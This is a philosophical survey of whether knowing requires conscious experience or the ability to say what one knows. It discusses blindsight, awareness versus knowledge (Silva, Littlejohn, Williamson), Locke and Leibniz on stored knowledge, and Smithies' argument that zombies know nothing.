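# Knowing, awareness and speech: whether knowledge requires consciousness or the ability to say what one knows

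## The words and the questions in dispute

Knowing something requires being right about it, and philosophers have long disagreed about what else it requires. This report covers two of their disputes. The first is whether knowing is a form of awareness, so that only something conscious could know anything. The second is whether knowing consists in being able to say what one knows or in what one can do. Both questions become pressing for subjects that cannot speak for themselves, such as infants, animals, some patients with brain damage and, lately, machines.

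Two imaginary cases raise the question of what a learner knows. In the first, a pigeon in a laboratory box has two keys (small discs that it can peck), one lit red and the other green. Pecking the red key brings grain, and pecking the green key brings nothing. After some weeks the pigeon pecks only the red key, whichever side it is on, but it cannot say anything about it. In the second, a pupil can recite the formula for solving quadratic equations, x = (−b ± √(b² − 4ac)) / 2a, but cannot use it to solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0. He does not realise that a is 1, b is −5 and c is 6, which would give him the answers 3 and 2.

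### Kinds of knowledge

"Know" covers several kinds of knowledge, which is part of the difficulty. Propositional knowledge is knowing that something is so, for example that the shop is shut. Know-how is knowing how to do something, and Cath (2019), in *Knowing How*, gives dancing the tango and solving a certain equation as examples. Knowledge by acquaintance is knowing a person or place. *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Susan, who may know that Alyssa is a musician, which is propositional knowledge, and may also know Alyssa, which is knowledge by acquaintance.

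Not everyone accepts these divisions. In 1912 Bertrand Russell separated knowledge of truths from knowledge of things, roughly as French separates *savoir* from *connaître*, and most philosophers since have concentrated on truths. Moss (2025), in *Knowledge-that Is Knowledge-of*, argues that they chose the wrong kind to focus on. On her account there is a single generic kind of knowledge, in which a thing is to some degree revealed to the knower, who gains some facility with it as a result. Knowing a fact is therefore a case of knowing a thing. With a colour, she suggests, the facility is being able to recognise it again or tell it from similar colours. The pigeon can do this with red. It is harder to judge whether red is "revealed" to the pigeon, and a sceptic will first ask whether the bird has any experience of red.

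The boundary between propositional knowledge and know-how is also in dispute. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked the view, which he called the intellectualist legend, that knowing how to do something comes down to knowing truths about it. One of his arguments, from 1946, closely fits the case of the pupil. *Knowledge How*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts it. A student understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but does not see that the conclusion follows. His teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The student accepts this and still does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher can keep adding such truths forever without helping him see it. Ryle concluded that to know a rule is to be able to perform an operation, and that a person shows this knowledge by performing the operation, not by citing the rule.

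Intellectualists can reply that the student may never have understood the premises, because part of understanding "if" is being disposed to draw the conclusion. By the same reasoning, the pupil's recitation is consistent with two explanations. Either he knows a truth about quadratic equations but lacks the skill to use it, or he has learnt a string of sounds and knows no truth about equations.

A similar puzzle arises about skill. A learner watches a swimmer while an instructor correctly tells her that this is a way in which she could swim too. She now knows a truth about how to swim, but she may still be unable to swim. Intellectualists answer that she would need to grasp this truth under what they call a practical mode of presentation, one tied to carrying out the movements herself. Their critics find this notion obscure, and some suspect that it presupposes the know-how it is meant to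 explain.

### From true belief to knowledge

Propositional knowledge has a textbook definition, though few philosophers would now defend it as it stands. A person knows that P if and only if P is true, she believes that P, and she is justified in believing it. The truth condition means that nobody can know that eighty-four is a prime number, because it isn't one. The justification condition is meant to exclude beliefs that are true only by luck. If William believes for no reason that a coin will land tails, and it does, his belief was true, but he didn't know that the coin would land tails.

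A belief may count as justified here even if the believer can't give an argument for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that most people know that five plus five equals ten but would be at a loss to justify it. Philosophers disagree about what justification is. On one internalist view, whether a person's belief is justified depends only on what she can find by introspection. Process reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it came from a reliable process, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as one that produces mostly true beliefs, or a high ratio of true beliefs to false ones. The believer need not have any idea that the process is reliable.

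A justified true belief may still not be knowledge. Around 770 the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described a thirsty traveller who takes a mirage for water and, on reaching the spot, finds real water under a rock. Edmund Gettier made the problem famous in 1963 with two cases in which someone infers a true belief from a false one that he had good reason to hold. In a later example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports, Henry drives through a county full of barn façades and happens to look at its one real barn. His eyes are working normally and his belief that he sees a barn is true, but most philosophers judge that he does not know it. No revision of the definition of knowledge as justified true belief has won general acceptance.

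The definition mentions neither experience nor speech, so if knowledge requires either, it must be because belief or justification does. Someone who thinks only speakers can have beliefs will deny that the pigeon has any. Someone who thinks justification depends on what a subject can find by introspection will ask whether a pigeon introspects. A reliabilist will have no objection about justification, because the process behind the pigeon's pecking is very reliable, but even she must establish that the pigeon has a belief before saying that it knows anything.

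The word "know" is also used more loosely. If a teacher asks how many pupils know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, the correct count may simply be the number who say "Vienna". Some philosophers take this as evidence that "know" has a lightweight sense that requires only true belief, while others call it loose talk. By the teacher's standard, the pupil with the formula would count as knowing.

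### Consciousness and awareness

The word "consciousness" is also ambiguous. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, called it a mongrel concept and distinguished two of its senses. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with a toothache or the taste of coffee. A state is access conscious if its content is available for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. Block did not make availability for speech a necessary condition, because he wanted to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states. He gave it the least weight of the three, but conceded that it is often the best practical guide. Its role as a guide explains much of the confusion in this area, because experimenters usually find out what people are conscious of by asking them, and it is easy to then treat the answer as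 the consciousness itself.

Each kind seems able to occur without the other. Block imagines someone deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside the window for some time. In his view, she experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. For the reverse case, he starts from blindsight. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet when made to guess whether a line flashed there is vertical or horizontal, they guess reliably. Block then imagines a "superblindsighter" who needs no prompting. The information pops into his thoughts, and he says he knows there is a horizontal line in his blind field although he does not see it. He would have access to the visual information without a visual experience of the line.

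Being conscious also differs from being conscious of something. In an example from Silva's *Awareness*, a physician can report that a patient is conscious without any view about what the patient is conscious of. This distinction differs from Block's, because experience can also be of things. In Block's example, an animal with no concept of a square can still have an experience of one.

"Awareness" has two distinct uses here. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (1995) proposed reserving "consciousness" for experience and using "awareness" for the functions that surround it, such as telling stimuli apart, reporting one's own states and controlling behaviour. He calls explaining how a system performs these functions an "easy" problem, because science knows how to approach it even if the details take a century or two. The hard problem is why any experience accompanies them.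 In his sense, a pigeon that tells red from green has at least some awareness, but whether it is conscious remains an open question. Silva uses "awareness" for a relation to things, including facts, and holds that being aware of a fact (factual awareness) requires more than being aware of an object. Looking at a cat in good light is enough to be aware of the cat, but being aware that the cat is nearby also requires the concept of a cat.

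### Four questions about a knower

With these terms, we can separate four questions that writers on knowledge often conflate: whether the knower has experience, whether it is aware of the fact it knows, whether it is aware of knowing that fact, and whether it can say what it knows.

The answers seem to vary independently. Silva observes that someone who has learnt her multiplication tables is aware that five times five is twenty-five even while she thinks about lunch, so awareness of a fact does not require attention to it. A person can also say what he knows without being aware that he knows it. In an example by the philosopher Colin Radford, a quiz contestant called Albert thinks he has no idea when Queen Elizabeth died, but he guesses 1603 and is right about this and most of the other questions. Radford held that Albert knew the date because he had learnt it and never forgotten it. The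 superblindsighter would be aware of the line, aware that he knows about it and able to say so, but would not experience seeing it. He does have other experiences, so we need to ask both whether the knower is a conscious being at all and whether it experiences the particular thing it knows. Only the first question arises for zombies, imagined beings that function as people do but have no experience.

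"Can it say what it knows?" also combines two different questions, whether it can state a fact and whether it can give grounds for that fact. Albert can state the date but has no grounds to offer, and the pupil can state his formula but cannot derive it.

Definitions can make some of these distinctions disappear. Chalmers, in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, describes materialists who grant that consciousness exists only if the word means something like "reportability". For them, whether a creature is conscious and whether it can report its states are the same question by definition, so a pigeon would probably not count as conscious.

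### Four positions

Most of the answers philosophers and psychologists have given fall under four headings. The table lists each in a simple form, with the verdict its holders would probably reach first on the two cases.

| Position | What knowing is | The pigeon | The pupil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness-based | Being consciously aware of a fact, or having a belief that rests on conscious experience | Knows something only if it has experience, which its pecking does not establish | Knows how the formula runs; knows what it means only if he grasps that too |
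| Language-based | Being able to state a truth and, in stricter versions, to give reasons for it | Knows nothing; it responds to red | Knows the formula if stating it is enough; does not if he must also explain it |
| Behaviourist | Being disposed to act correctly in the right circumstances | Knows which key to peck | Knows how to recite the formula and not how to solve equations |
| Functionalist | Being in an inner state with the right causes, effects and links to other states | Knows if the state behind the pecking also guides other behaviour | Does not know the formula, because what he stored has no links to problems |

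Behaviourists and functionalists seem similar here, but they disagree about what goes on inside. Ryle, often classed with the behaviourists, denied that an action counts as "intelligent" only because an inner act of grasping a truth accompanies it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* explains. The psychologist B. F. Skinner treated private events as behaviour too. A functionalist, by contrast, locates knowledge in inner states and defines those states by what they do, whatever they are made of. She would therefore want to see more of the pigeon's behaviour before deciding whether it knows something, such as whether it stops pecking when it is full and whether it goes to a door if the red light appears there instead of on a key.

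### What a dissociation can refute

Experiments can address those questions, and one might hope they would settle the whole dispute. They usually look for a dissociation, a finding that one capacity is present without another that was expected to go with it. The obvious argument from blindsight is that the patient knows a line is vertical but is not conscious of the line, so knowing is not a form of consciousness.

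The argument is valid, but experiments can support only part of it. Trials can show that the patient answers correctly far more often than chance would predict and that he denies seeing anything, though his denial may not be accurate. They cannot show that his correct answers express knowledge. A defender of the consciousness-based position can accept every result and reply that the man is guessing, as he himself would say. More trials would not change her mind, and it is not obvious that they should. Similarly, some philosophers deny that Albert knew the date, and quizzing him further would not refute them. In general, a dissociation refutes the claim that two things are identical only if the parties agree that one of them really is present without the other.

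Block chose a notion of access on which a blindsight patient's guesses do not count as access. He said he had done so mainly to suit his argument, and added, "There is no right or wrong here." A recent exchange over his distinction also concerns the choice of definitions. Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, propose that experience-like content and access are each necessary for consciousness, so a state with only one of them is unconscious processing. Phillips, in *In defense of a distinction*, objects that Block may be wrong to claim that experience can occur without access, but that nobody can disprove the claim by "conceptual fiat". He is right, and the warning applies to both sides in the dispute about knowledge, whether they call every above-chance response "knowledge" or refuse the word to everything unconscious.

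Which cases count as counterexamples also depends on the exact claim. If the claim is that knowing a fact and being conscious of it are the same thing, a case of either without the other refutes it. If the claim is only that knowing a fact requires being conscious of it, only a case of knowing without consciousness refutes it. Blindsight does not refute the claim that only a conscious *being* can know anything, since the patient is awake and talking to the experimenter.

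To make progress, both sides need a criterion for applying the word "know" that does not already assume the answer. One candidate is how competent speakers use the word. Another is what the state enables a person to do, and experiments bear on this one. Patients with actual blindsight do poorly by this second criterion. They guess when given a small set of options, but they do not reason from what they have picked up or act on it unprompted. The superblindsighter could do both, and it would be hard to deny that he knows. As far as Block could tell in 1995, no such patient existed.

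## How people use "know" and "aware"

Ordinary speech is an obvious place to look for a standard that favours neither side. As Silva points out, people often talk about being aware of facts. They do so to criticise ("you were aware that it was wrong"), to make excuses, and to pass on news, as when an official asks a traveller whether she is aware that the border has closed. "Know" would work equally well in these sentences. That suggests a short argument for the consciousness-based position: to know a fact is to be aware of it, to be aware of something is to be conscious of it, and so to know a fact is to be conscious of it. Philosophers have challenged both premises, mostly by asking which sentences a competent speaker would accept.

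### Awareness of things and awareness of facts

The argument depends on the distinction between awareness of things and awareness of facts, which the philosopher Fred Dretske set out in his 1993 essay "Conscious Experience" (included in Noë and Thompson's *Vision and Mind*, 2002). When Dretske first saw an armadillo, on a road in Texas, he did not know what armadillos were, but he saw it well enough to swerve around it. So he was aware of an armadillo without being aware that it was one. Similarly, a cat can smell burning toast as well as the cook can, but only the cook is aware that the toast is burning. Dretske claims that, in general, awareness of a thing never requires awareness of any particular fact about it.

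Grammar can hide whether a sentence reports awareness of a thing or of a fact. Suppose someone looks carefully at a speckled hen with 27 speckles on the near side and sees every speckle, but does not count them. She is aware of all the speckles but not of their number, because being aware of their number means being aware that there are 27. Some phrases can be read either way. Suppose a man talks to his friend Tom for twenty minutes in broad daylight and fails to notice Tom's new moustache. He is aware of the difference in Tom's appearance in the sense that he saw the moustache, which is the difference, but not in the sense that he was aware anything had changed.

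Dretske applies the distinction to animals too. The psychologist Heinrich Klüver trained monkeys to choose the larger of two rectangles, and they went on choosing the larger one when the sizes changed. Dretske takes the trained monkeys to be aware that one rectangle is larger than the other. He thinks they were already aware of the rectangles, and of whatever made them differ, before the training taught them this fact. He admits that some philosophers would be uneasy about attributing beliefs to monkeys, but he doesn't argue the point. The pigeon with its red and green keys would presumably pass his test as well, but someone who doubts that it has beliefs has no reason yet to change their mind.

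Only awareness of facts could be the same thing as propositional knowledge. Knowing a person takes more than being aware of them. Silva notes that someone who watches Bob Dylan cross the street is aware of him but does not thereby know him. With know-how, it is much harder to find a difference, for example between being aware of how to ride a bicycle and knowing how to ride one.

### The case for identity

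In *Knowledge and Awareness*, Littlejohn formulates the identity thesis as the claim that a person is aware that P if and only if she knows that P. Several similarities support it. Both states require that P be true and that the person have the relevant concepts, and neither requires attention. Both also exclude at least some kinds of luck. If a pill gives someone the random belief that a clown has just stumbled into a tree near her home, and this happens to be true, she neither knows it nor is aware of it. Finally, neither "knows that" nor "is aware that" indicates how the person came by the fact, whereas "sees that", "hears that" and "remembers that" do.

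Silva, who rejects the identity thesis, accepts all these similarities. He also accepts that anyone who knows a fact is aware of it, because "she knows that he arrived, but she's not aware of the fact" sounds like a contradiction. The dispute is therefore over whether everyone who is aware of a fact also knows it.

Dretske supports the thesis less firmly than his place in this debate suggests. He reports that epistemologists usually count seeing or smelling that something is so as a way of knowing it, but he says he needs only the weaker claim that awareness of a fact involves concepts and the sort of intellectual capacity used in thought and belief. He treats belief as the normal form of this awareness.

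Littlejohn needs the full identity between being aware of a fact and knowing it, because he uses it against the popular demand that knowledge rest on reasons the knower can access. Duncan Pritchard had proposed that when someone knows a fact through perception, her belief is supported by reasons she can find by reflection. Littlejohn argues that if such a reason is a fact, having access to it means being aware of it, which on the identity thesis means knowing it. If all knowledge had to rest on accessible reasons, she could then know one fact only if she already knew a second that supported it, and the second only if she already knew a third, and so on without end.

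He gives up the demand for grounds, arguing that there was never any reason to expect every knower to have them. In an example he borrows from Elizabeth Anscombe, you know which of your crossed legs is on top without working it out from a tickle or any other clue. If someone asked how you know, you would have nothing to cite.

Silva would rather keep the link between knowledge and reasons and drop the identity. In *Basic knowledge and the normativity of knowledge* (2021), he discusses the crossed legs and chicken-sexers, who, as philosophers describe them, can tell male chicks from female ones without knowing what visual cues they use. He proposes that awareness of a fact gives a person a reason and does not itself rest on further reasons, so the regress stops there. In cases like these, the fact a person comes to know is itself her reason for believing it. Littlejohn had already called this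 odd, since the fact that it is raining could hardly *convince* you that it is raining. The objection works if a reason has to persuade, but Silva requires only that the fact favour the belief and that the person be in a position to be aware of the fact and reliably able to use it.

### Awareness without knowledge

This solution works only if people can be aware of facts they do not know. Silva (2023), in *Awareness and the Substructure of Knowledge*, offers three kinds of cases, each lacking something he thinks knowledge requires.

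In some cases, according to Silva, a person is aware of something without believing it. Silva assumes that a person lacks a belief if she has none of the dispositions that go with it, such as dispositions to assert it, act on it and reason from it. In one case, a careful logician deduces a conclusion that she has never considered before. Knowing that she sometimes makes mistakes, she checks the proof three times before she believes the conclusion. Silva says that she was aware that it was true before she finished checking. In another case, a driver called Barney looks at a real barn in a region where all the barns are real. Someone has given him a slight reason to suspect fakes, and he is so cautious that he forms no belief either way. According to Silva, Barney sees that there is a barn there, and so he is aware that there is one.

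In another example, from Christopher Peacocke, a dental patient with a numb jaw opens his mouth when the dentist asks, and is aware that he is opening it although he feels nothing. Peacocke says that this awareness is not a kind of belief. That may well be true, but it does not follow that the patient has no belief. If asked, he would surely say that his mouth was opening, and by Silva's own test that is a sign that he believes it.

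In other cases the person is right by luck. Henry happened to look at the one real barn among the façades, and several philosophers hold that he can see that it is a barn even if he does not know it. In an example from Silva, Zenen lives with Craig, whose identical twin Brian visits once a year without warning. Zenen looks straight at Craig and correctly believes that Craig is in the house. But Brian has just pulled up in a taxi, and if Zenen had been looking out of the window, he would have mistaken Brian for Craig and believed that Craig was out. Silva judges that Zenen is aware that Craig is in the house. In the last kind of case, Gödel proves a theorem, but then people he has every reason to trust give him strong but false evidence that he made a mistake. He cannot stop believing the theorem. Silva holds that he is still aware that it is true, though he no longer has good enough reason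 to believe it.

What cases of awareness without belief prove depends on what else one assumes. Silva (2019), in *Beliefless Knowing*, assumed that awareness entails knowledge and used such cases to argue that knowledge does not require belief. He has since added a note to the abstract saying that the main thesis turned on an "unwittingly false assumption", that factual awareness just is knowledge. In his later book he holds that knowledge does require belief, and concludes from similar cases that awareness is not the same as knowledge. Littlejohn holds both that awareness is knowledge and that knowledge requires belief, so he has to reject the cases. He argues that being aware that a cheese is a washed-rind cheese takes a use of concepts that is distinctive of belief and that nothing in perceptual experience involves, so anyone who is aware of it believes it.

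The cases alone don't settle whether someone can be aware of something without knowing it. We can easily say that the conclusion *seemed* to the logician to follow, and that she became aware that it did when she finished checking. The cases of luck are harder to redescribe. Zenen is looking at Craig and has a true belief about where he is, so it would be strange to call him unaware of it. But many people would also say that he knows. Silva acknowledges that non-philosophers tend to grant knowledge in the barn cases, while most epistemologists who publish on them refuse it. He explains this by saying that awareness with good reasons is so close to knowledge that people confuse the two. If they do, though, their judgements are poor evidence about which of the two Zenen has.

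On Silva's account, being aware of a fact means representing it truly because of a sufficiently reliable ability to form true representations. Knowing the fact also requires a belief that is held for sufficient reasons and could not easily have been false. Knowledge is therefore one kind of awareness. The definition of awareness does not mention speech, experience or belief. Belief is the first thing a sceptic would deny the pigeon, but even without that requirement she would still ask whether the bird has the relevant concepts.

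### Degrees, ignorance and the most general state

Silva also has an argument from grammar. People can be somewhat, vaguely or fully aware that something is so. He suggests that many people are very aware that the climate is changing but only somewhat aware of how serious the long-term effects will be. "Know that" does not take degrees in this way, and we don't say that someone "somewhat knows" that the shop is shut. The philosopher Stephen Hetherington once defended degrees of propositional knowledge, but Silva finds Jason Stanley's linguistic evidence against them strong. Silva thinks the difference matters beyond grammar, because when one condition explains another and only one of them comes in degrees, we often take the graded one to be more basic. For example, we explain whether someone passed an examination, which is not a matter of degree, by their marks, which are.

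The argument has some force, but it depends on what the degrees measure. "Very aware that the climate is changing" might describe how often a person thinks about the fact, or how well she grasps what it means for her, while her awareness of the fact itself is all or nothing. In "she knows full well that he is lying", "full well" seems only to add emphasis, since people don't say "she knows half well". "Fully" in "fully aware" may sometimes do the same, but "somewhat aware" is harder to explain as emphasis.

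Even a real difference in grammar need not reflect a difference between two states. Suppose an airline counts a bag as heavy exactly when it weighs over 23 kilos. We can call a bag "very heavy" but not "very over 23 kilos", although "heavy" and "over 23 kilos" pick out the same bags. Williamson (2000), in *A State of Mind*, makes the related point that having a gold tooth and having a tooth made of the element with atomic number 79 are the same state, although the two concepts are different. Linguistic tests are good at showing that two expressions differ in meaning, but it takes a further argument to show that they stand for different things.

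One such argument concerns ignorance. "Ignorant of the fact that" and "unaware of the fact that" seem to be synonyms, so ignorance looks like the absence of awareness. Silva (2025), in *The Ignorance Dilemma and Awareness-First Epistemology*, argues that a person can fail to know a fact without being ignorant of it. On a strict theory of knowledge, Zenen doesn't know where Craig is, but it is then hard to explain why he isn't ignorant of it. A theory lenient enough to explain that implies that he knows. Silva recommends the strict theory, with an added account of awareness to explain why Zenen isn't ignorant. A defender of identity will reply that if Zenen isn't ignorant, he knows, so the argument will persuade only those who already agree that he doesn't know.

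The most systematic rival to Silva's view is Williamson's. He takes knowing to be a state of mind in its own right, not a belief with truth and other things added, and he characterizes it using a class of expressions. Each typically joins a word for something animate to a "that" clause, as in "Olga remembers that it rained". Each implies that the clause is true. Each also attributes to the subject an attitude to a proposition, which she must be able to grasp. The attitude must be a state, not a process, so one can say "she is proving that there are infinitely many primes" but not "she is knowing that there are". The meaning of the expression must not be composed from the meanings of its parts, which rules out "believes truly that". "Sees that", "remembers that" and "could feel that the bone was broken" all belong to the class.

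Williamson claims that knowing is the most general of these states, so anyone who is in one of them with respect to a fact knows that fact. "Is aware that" seems to fit his description well, except that it is built on an adjective. If awareness is one of these states, then being aware of a fact implies knowing it. Silva grants that knowing a fact implies being aware of it, so the identity thesis would follow.

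Silva treats awareness, rather than knowledge, as the most general state, and Poston's (2025) review of Silva's *Awareness and the Substructure of Knowledge* presents the book as opposed to Williamson on this point. Poston calls the project ambitious because Silva also aims to give a reductive analysis of knowledge, one that breaks the concept down into simpler ones. Williamson thinks this is impossible.

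Williamson has an answer to cases like Barney's. Suppose you look out at the rain, but misleading evidence persuades you that you may be hallucinating, and you give up your belief. Williamson says that you see a situation in which it is raining but do not see *that* it is raining, just as a person with no concept of chess can watch Olga playing chess but cannot see that she is playing chess. This new use of Dretske's distinction has a drawback, since you, unlike the person ignorant of chess, have all the concepts you need. Williamson says that you fail to see that it is raining because you do not know that what you see is rain. Silva could accept that you are ignorant of your own situation and still insist that you saw that it was raining. Ordinary speakers rarely need to choose between these descriptions, so their usage does not strongly favour either.

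### The unconfident examinee

Radford's Albert, who thought he was guessing when he dated the death of Queen Elizabeth, seems to have knowledge without belief. Williamson discusses a similar examinee, who thinks she is guessing but reliably gives correct dates because of history lessons she has forgotten. He grants that it would not be an obvious misuse of English to say that she knows that the battle of Agincourt was in 1415 without believing it. But if her teacher had taught her the wrong dates and she repeated them with the same lack of confidence, we would want to say that she was in something like a state of belief, because something has to explain her consistent errors. She is in that same state when the dates are right. Williamson concludes that it is not very clear whether she knows or whether she believes, and that the case is no clear counterexample to the view that knowing entails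 believing.

Blake Myers-Schulz and Eric Schwitzgebel (2013), in *Knowing That P without Believing That P*, gave participants five stories, including a version of Radford's, and found that people were much more willing to say that the examinee knew the answer than that she believed it. David Rose and Jonathan Schaffer replied in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief* that "believe" can mean either having a thought actively in mind or having information stored and ready for use. They argued that the examinee believes the answer only in the second sense. When Rose and Schaffer worded the question to bring out that sense, people's answers fitted the traditional view that knowledge requires belief.

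The reply is good, and it illustrates a general weakness of such surveys. A participant who says that the examinee does not believe the answer may mean that she has no such belief or only that she is not confident of the answer, and counting responses does not show which. Still, the results suggest that many people will attribute knowledge to someone who lacks confidence and has no idea that she knows.

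The examinee is also awkward for the one principle that Silva and Littlejohn share, that knowing a fact requires being aware of it. It is fairly natural to say that she knows the date, but much less natural to say that she is aware that the battle was in 1415. If that impression is right, someone can know a fact without being aware of it. Both would probably answer that she is aware of the fact but doesn't realize that she is. That answer is consistent, but it corrects ordinary usage to fit the theory.

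"Know" and "believe" also behave differently in sentences that have nothing to do with confidence. If I have predicted rain, "you know what I predicted" can mean that you know I predicted rain, but "you believe what I predicted" can only mean that you agree with me. The philosopher Zeno Vendler explained such differences by saying that we know facts and believe propositions, and that a fact is not just a true proposition. Williamson points out that even if Vendler is right, everyone who knows a fact might still believe the corresponding proposition.

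### "Aware of" and "conscious of"

The remaining premise of the argument for the consciousness-based position is that awareness is consciousness. Dretske used the two words as synonyms. He knew that ordinary usage sometimes separates them, but thought that no useful theory of consciousness should try to respect every nuance. He also held that anyone who is aware of a thing or a fact is a conscious being in a conscious state of some sort. Combined with the identity thesis, this implies that a being that is never conscious knows nothing.

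The equation looks right for some objects, such as pain. In *The Epistemology of Pain*, Dretske sides with those who think there are no unfelt pains, so on his view a person too distracted to be aware of her headache is not in pain during that time. The equation does not hold for facts, as the earlier example of the multiplication tables shows.

Silva allows that the two expressions have much in common. Both take degrees, both require that their object exist, and whoever is conscious of something is aware of it. But he gives several tests that separate them:

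- "Jack is aware" sounds unfinished until we hear what Jack is aware of, and "Jack is conscious" does not.
- It is strained to call someone conscious of a fact to which she is paying no attention at all, though she may well be aware of it.
- She can be "perceptually aware" that he has arrived, but "perceptually conscious" that he has arrived sounds wrong or means something else.
- A woman who has eaten toasted halloumi remains aware of what it is like when she falls asleep, because she remembers it, and she cannot be conscious of what it is like while she is unconscious.
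- "Consciously aware" makes sense, while "consciously conscious" does not say the same thing, if it says anything.

The first test is a matter of grammar, and Silva gives it little weight. The sleeper test is the strongest, because the sentences about her seem to differ in truth and not just in how they sound. Someone who shares Dretske's view could reply that he was writing mainly about perception, where the two words are much closer in meaning, and that "aware" applies to the sleeper only in a looser sense. They would then have to explain why "know" applies to the sleeper just as easily, which is part of the larger problem of stored knowledge.

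Silva draws a tentative conclusion from these differences about beings that have no experience. If awareness does not require consciousness, then zombies or sufficiently advanced language models could arguably be aware of facts and even know them. He mentions Declan Smithies as a source of resistance. The tests do make it hard to argue for the consciousness requirement from the word "aware" alone. But they do not establish the conclusion about zombies, because every example is about a person who is awake or will later wake. Speakers learnt to say "she is aware that he arrived" of people who have experiences, so their willingness to say it of someone asleep is weak evidence that it would be true of something that is never conscious.

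## Arguments over whether knowledge needs conscious experience

Around 1700, John Locke and G. W. Leibniz disagreed about a version of the question of what a sleeper knows. Many philosophers of the time believed that everyone is born knowing certain principles, such as "whatsoever is, is". Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding*, objected that small children have never had such a thought. He thought it "near a contradiction" to say that the principle was in their minds without their noticing it. He held that no proposition can be in a mind "which it was never yet conscious of".

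Locke argued that an unnoticed truth could be in a person's mind only in the sense that she is able to learn it. But in that sense every truth she could ever learn is in her mind at birth, and people who reject innate knowledge can accept that. In his view, calling the knowledge "implicit" does not help, because the word can only mean the same ability to learn. He thought a child knows that sweet is not bitter well before it can talk, so he did not make knowledge depend on speech.

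In *New Essays on Human Understanding* (put into modern English by Jonathan Bennett, 2005), a dialogue replying to Locke, Leibniz claims that we have a great many perceptions that we do not notice. People who live beside a mill stop attending to its noise, although it still affects their ears and, he thinks, their minds. He also argues that someone who hears the roar of the sea must hear each wave a little, because "a hundred thousand nothings can't make something". This doesn't quite follow. Each wave must have some effect on the listener, but that effect might be only a tremor in the ear that produces no perception until others join it.

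Leibniz's appeal to memory is harder to resist. We know countless things that we are not thinking about, and sometimes we cannot recall them even when we need them. Locke's follower concedes this and retreats to a weaker claim, that a person must have learnt whatever she knows, and so must once have known it explicitly. Leibniz asks why nature could not also have put truths in the mind without our noticing, if memory can keep them there that way.

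Memory is a bigger problem than innate ideas for the view that knowledge requires consciousness. A bookkeeper who knows that seven eights are fifty-six is conscious of nothing in dreamless sleep, but it would be strange to say that she stops knowing this when she falls asleep and learns it again when she wakes. So knowing a fact cannot just mean being conscious of it now. Having once been conscious of it is not enough either, since people forget. Anyone who ties knowledge to consciousness therefore has to explain what remains in the bookkeeper while she sleeps.

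### Stored knowledge as readiness to judge

The usual answer is that the bookkeeper keeps a disposition while she sleeps, just as a glass stays fragile in the cupboard. Declan Smithies defends a version of this answer in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, part of a Brains Blog series on his book *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness* (2019). He holds that to believe that P is to be disposed to judge that P when one considers whether P, and that a judgement is a conscious event. On this view, the bookkeeper's knowledge is unconscious, but it counts as knowledge because of the conscious judgement it would produce.

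A functionalist would agree that stored belief is a disposition, but would see no reason to single out conscious judgement. Kriegel, in *Phenomenal Grounds of Epistemic Value*, uses the example of a neighbour's belief that 13.78 is greater than 12.34. This belief could affect which of two books she buys, what she says if someone asks, and what else she infers. It could also lead her to judge consciously that it is true, but a functionalist treats that as one small part of the disposition, and a zombie could have all the other parts.

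Some philosophers reply that this small item is what makes the state a belief. Believing that Bob Dylan won the Nobel Prize is different from believing that Robert Zimmerman won it, although they are the same man. A brain state that carries information about Dylan carries it equally about Zimmerman. These philosophers conclude that only the conscious thought it would produce can make it a belief about him as Dylan. Kriegel calls this line of thought debatable, and one fairly simple objection is that the two beliefs also differ in their other effects. Someone who believes only that Dylan won will pick out "Dylan" but not "Zimmerman" from a list of prizewinners, and her zombie duplicate would do the same.

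The dispositional answer also brings back Locke's worry. The neighbour may never have compared those two numbers, though she would judge correctly as soon as she did. It is then unclear whether she already believed that one was greater or could merely work it out very quickly. Smithies rightly requires that the judgement *express* what she already believes, but her readiness to judge does not by itself show whether she meets this requirement.

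### Why a zombie would know nothing

Sleepers pose no great difficulty for this view, because they can wake up and make the judgement. Zombies never can. In the Brains Blog's *The Mental Lives of Zombies*, Smithies accepts that a zombie would know nothing at all. His argument has the following steps:

1. Nobody knows anything without justification for believing it.
2. All justification depends on phenomenal consciousness.
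3. A zombie has no phenomenal consciousness.
4. So a zombie has no justification for believing anything, and knows nothing.

Smithies assumes only that we can conceive of zombies, not that they are possible. He says that common sense and psychology both explain a good deal of behaviour by unconscious representations of the world, and that a zombie could have these. He calls the states it has in place of beliefs "z-liefs". A reader of the post objected that the distinction between beliefs and z-liefs then seems pointless, because a zombie would flee a burning house just as we would. Smithies answered that the zombie's states would cause it to run but would not give it a *reason* to run, or a reason to believe that the house was on fire.

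Smithies argues for the controversial second step in the Brains Blog's *Blindsight and Super-Blindsight*, starting from patients who guess correctly about things they say they cannot see. He agrees that such a patient can learn that his guesses are reliable and infer that the next one is probably right. The question is whether the patient can know what is there without such an inference, as you can know that the lights are on just by looking. Smithies compares him to someone who wakes from an operation with an implant that registers objects behind her head. If the doctor holds up some fingers there and asks how many, she will guess correctly, but it seems that she should not believe any particular answer until she finds out about the implant.

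He then argues that the information in the patient's visual system is not evidence. These patients tend not to form beliefs about the blind area until they learn that their guesses are reliable. This seems perfectly rational, since losing part of their sight has not impaired their ability to reason. A fully rational person believes what her evidence supports, so if the unconscious information were evidence, the patients would be less than fully rational to withhold belief.

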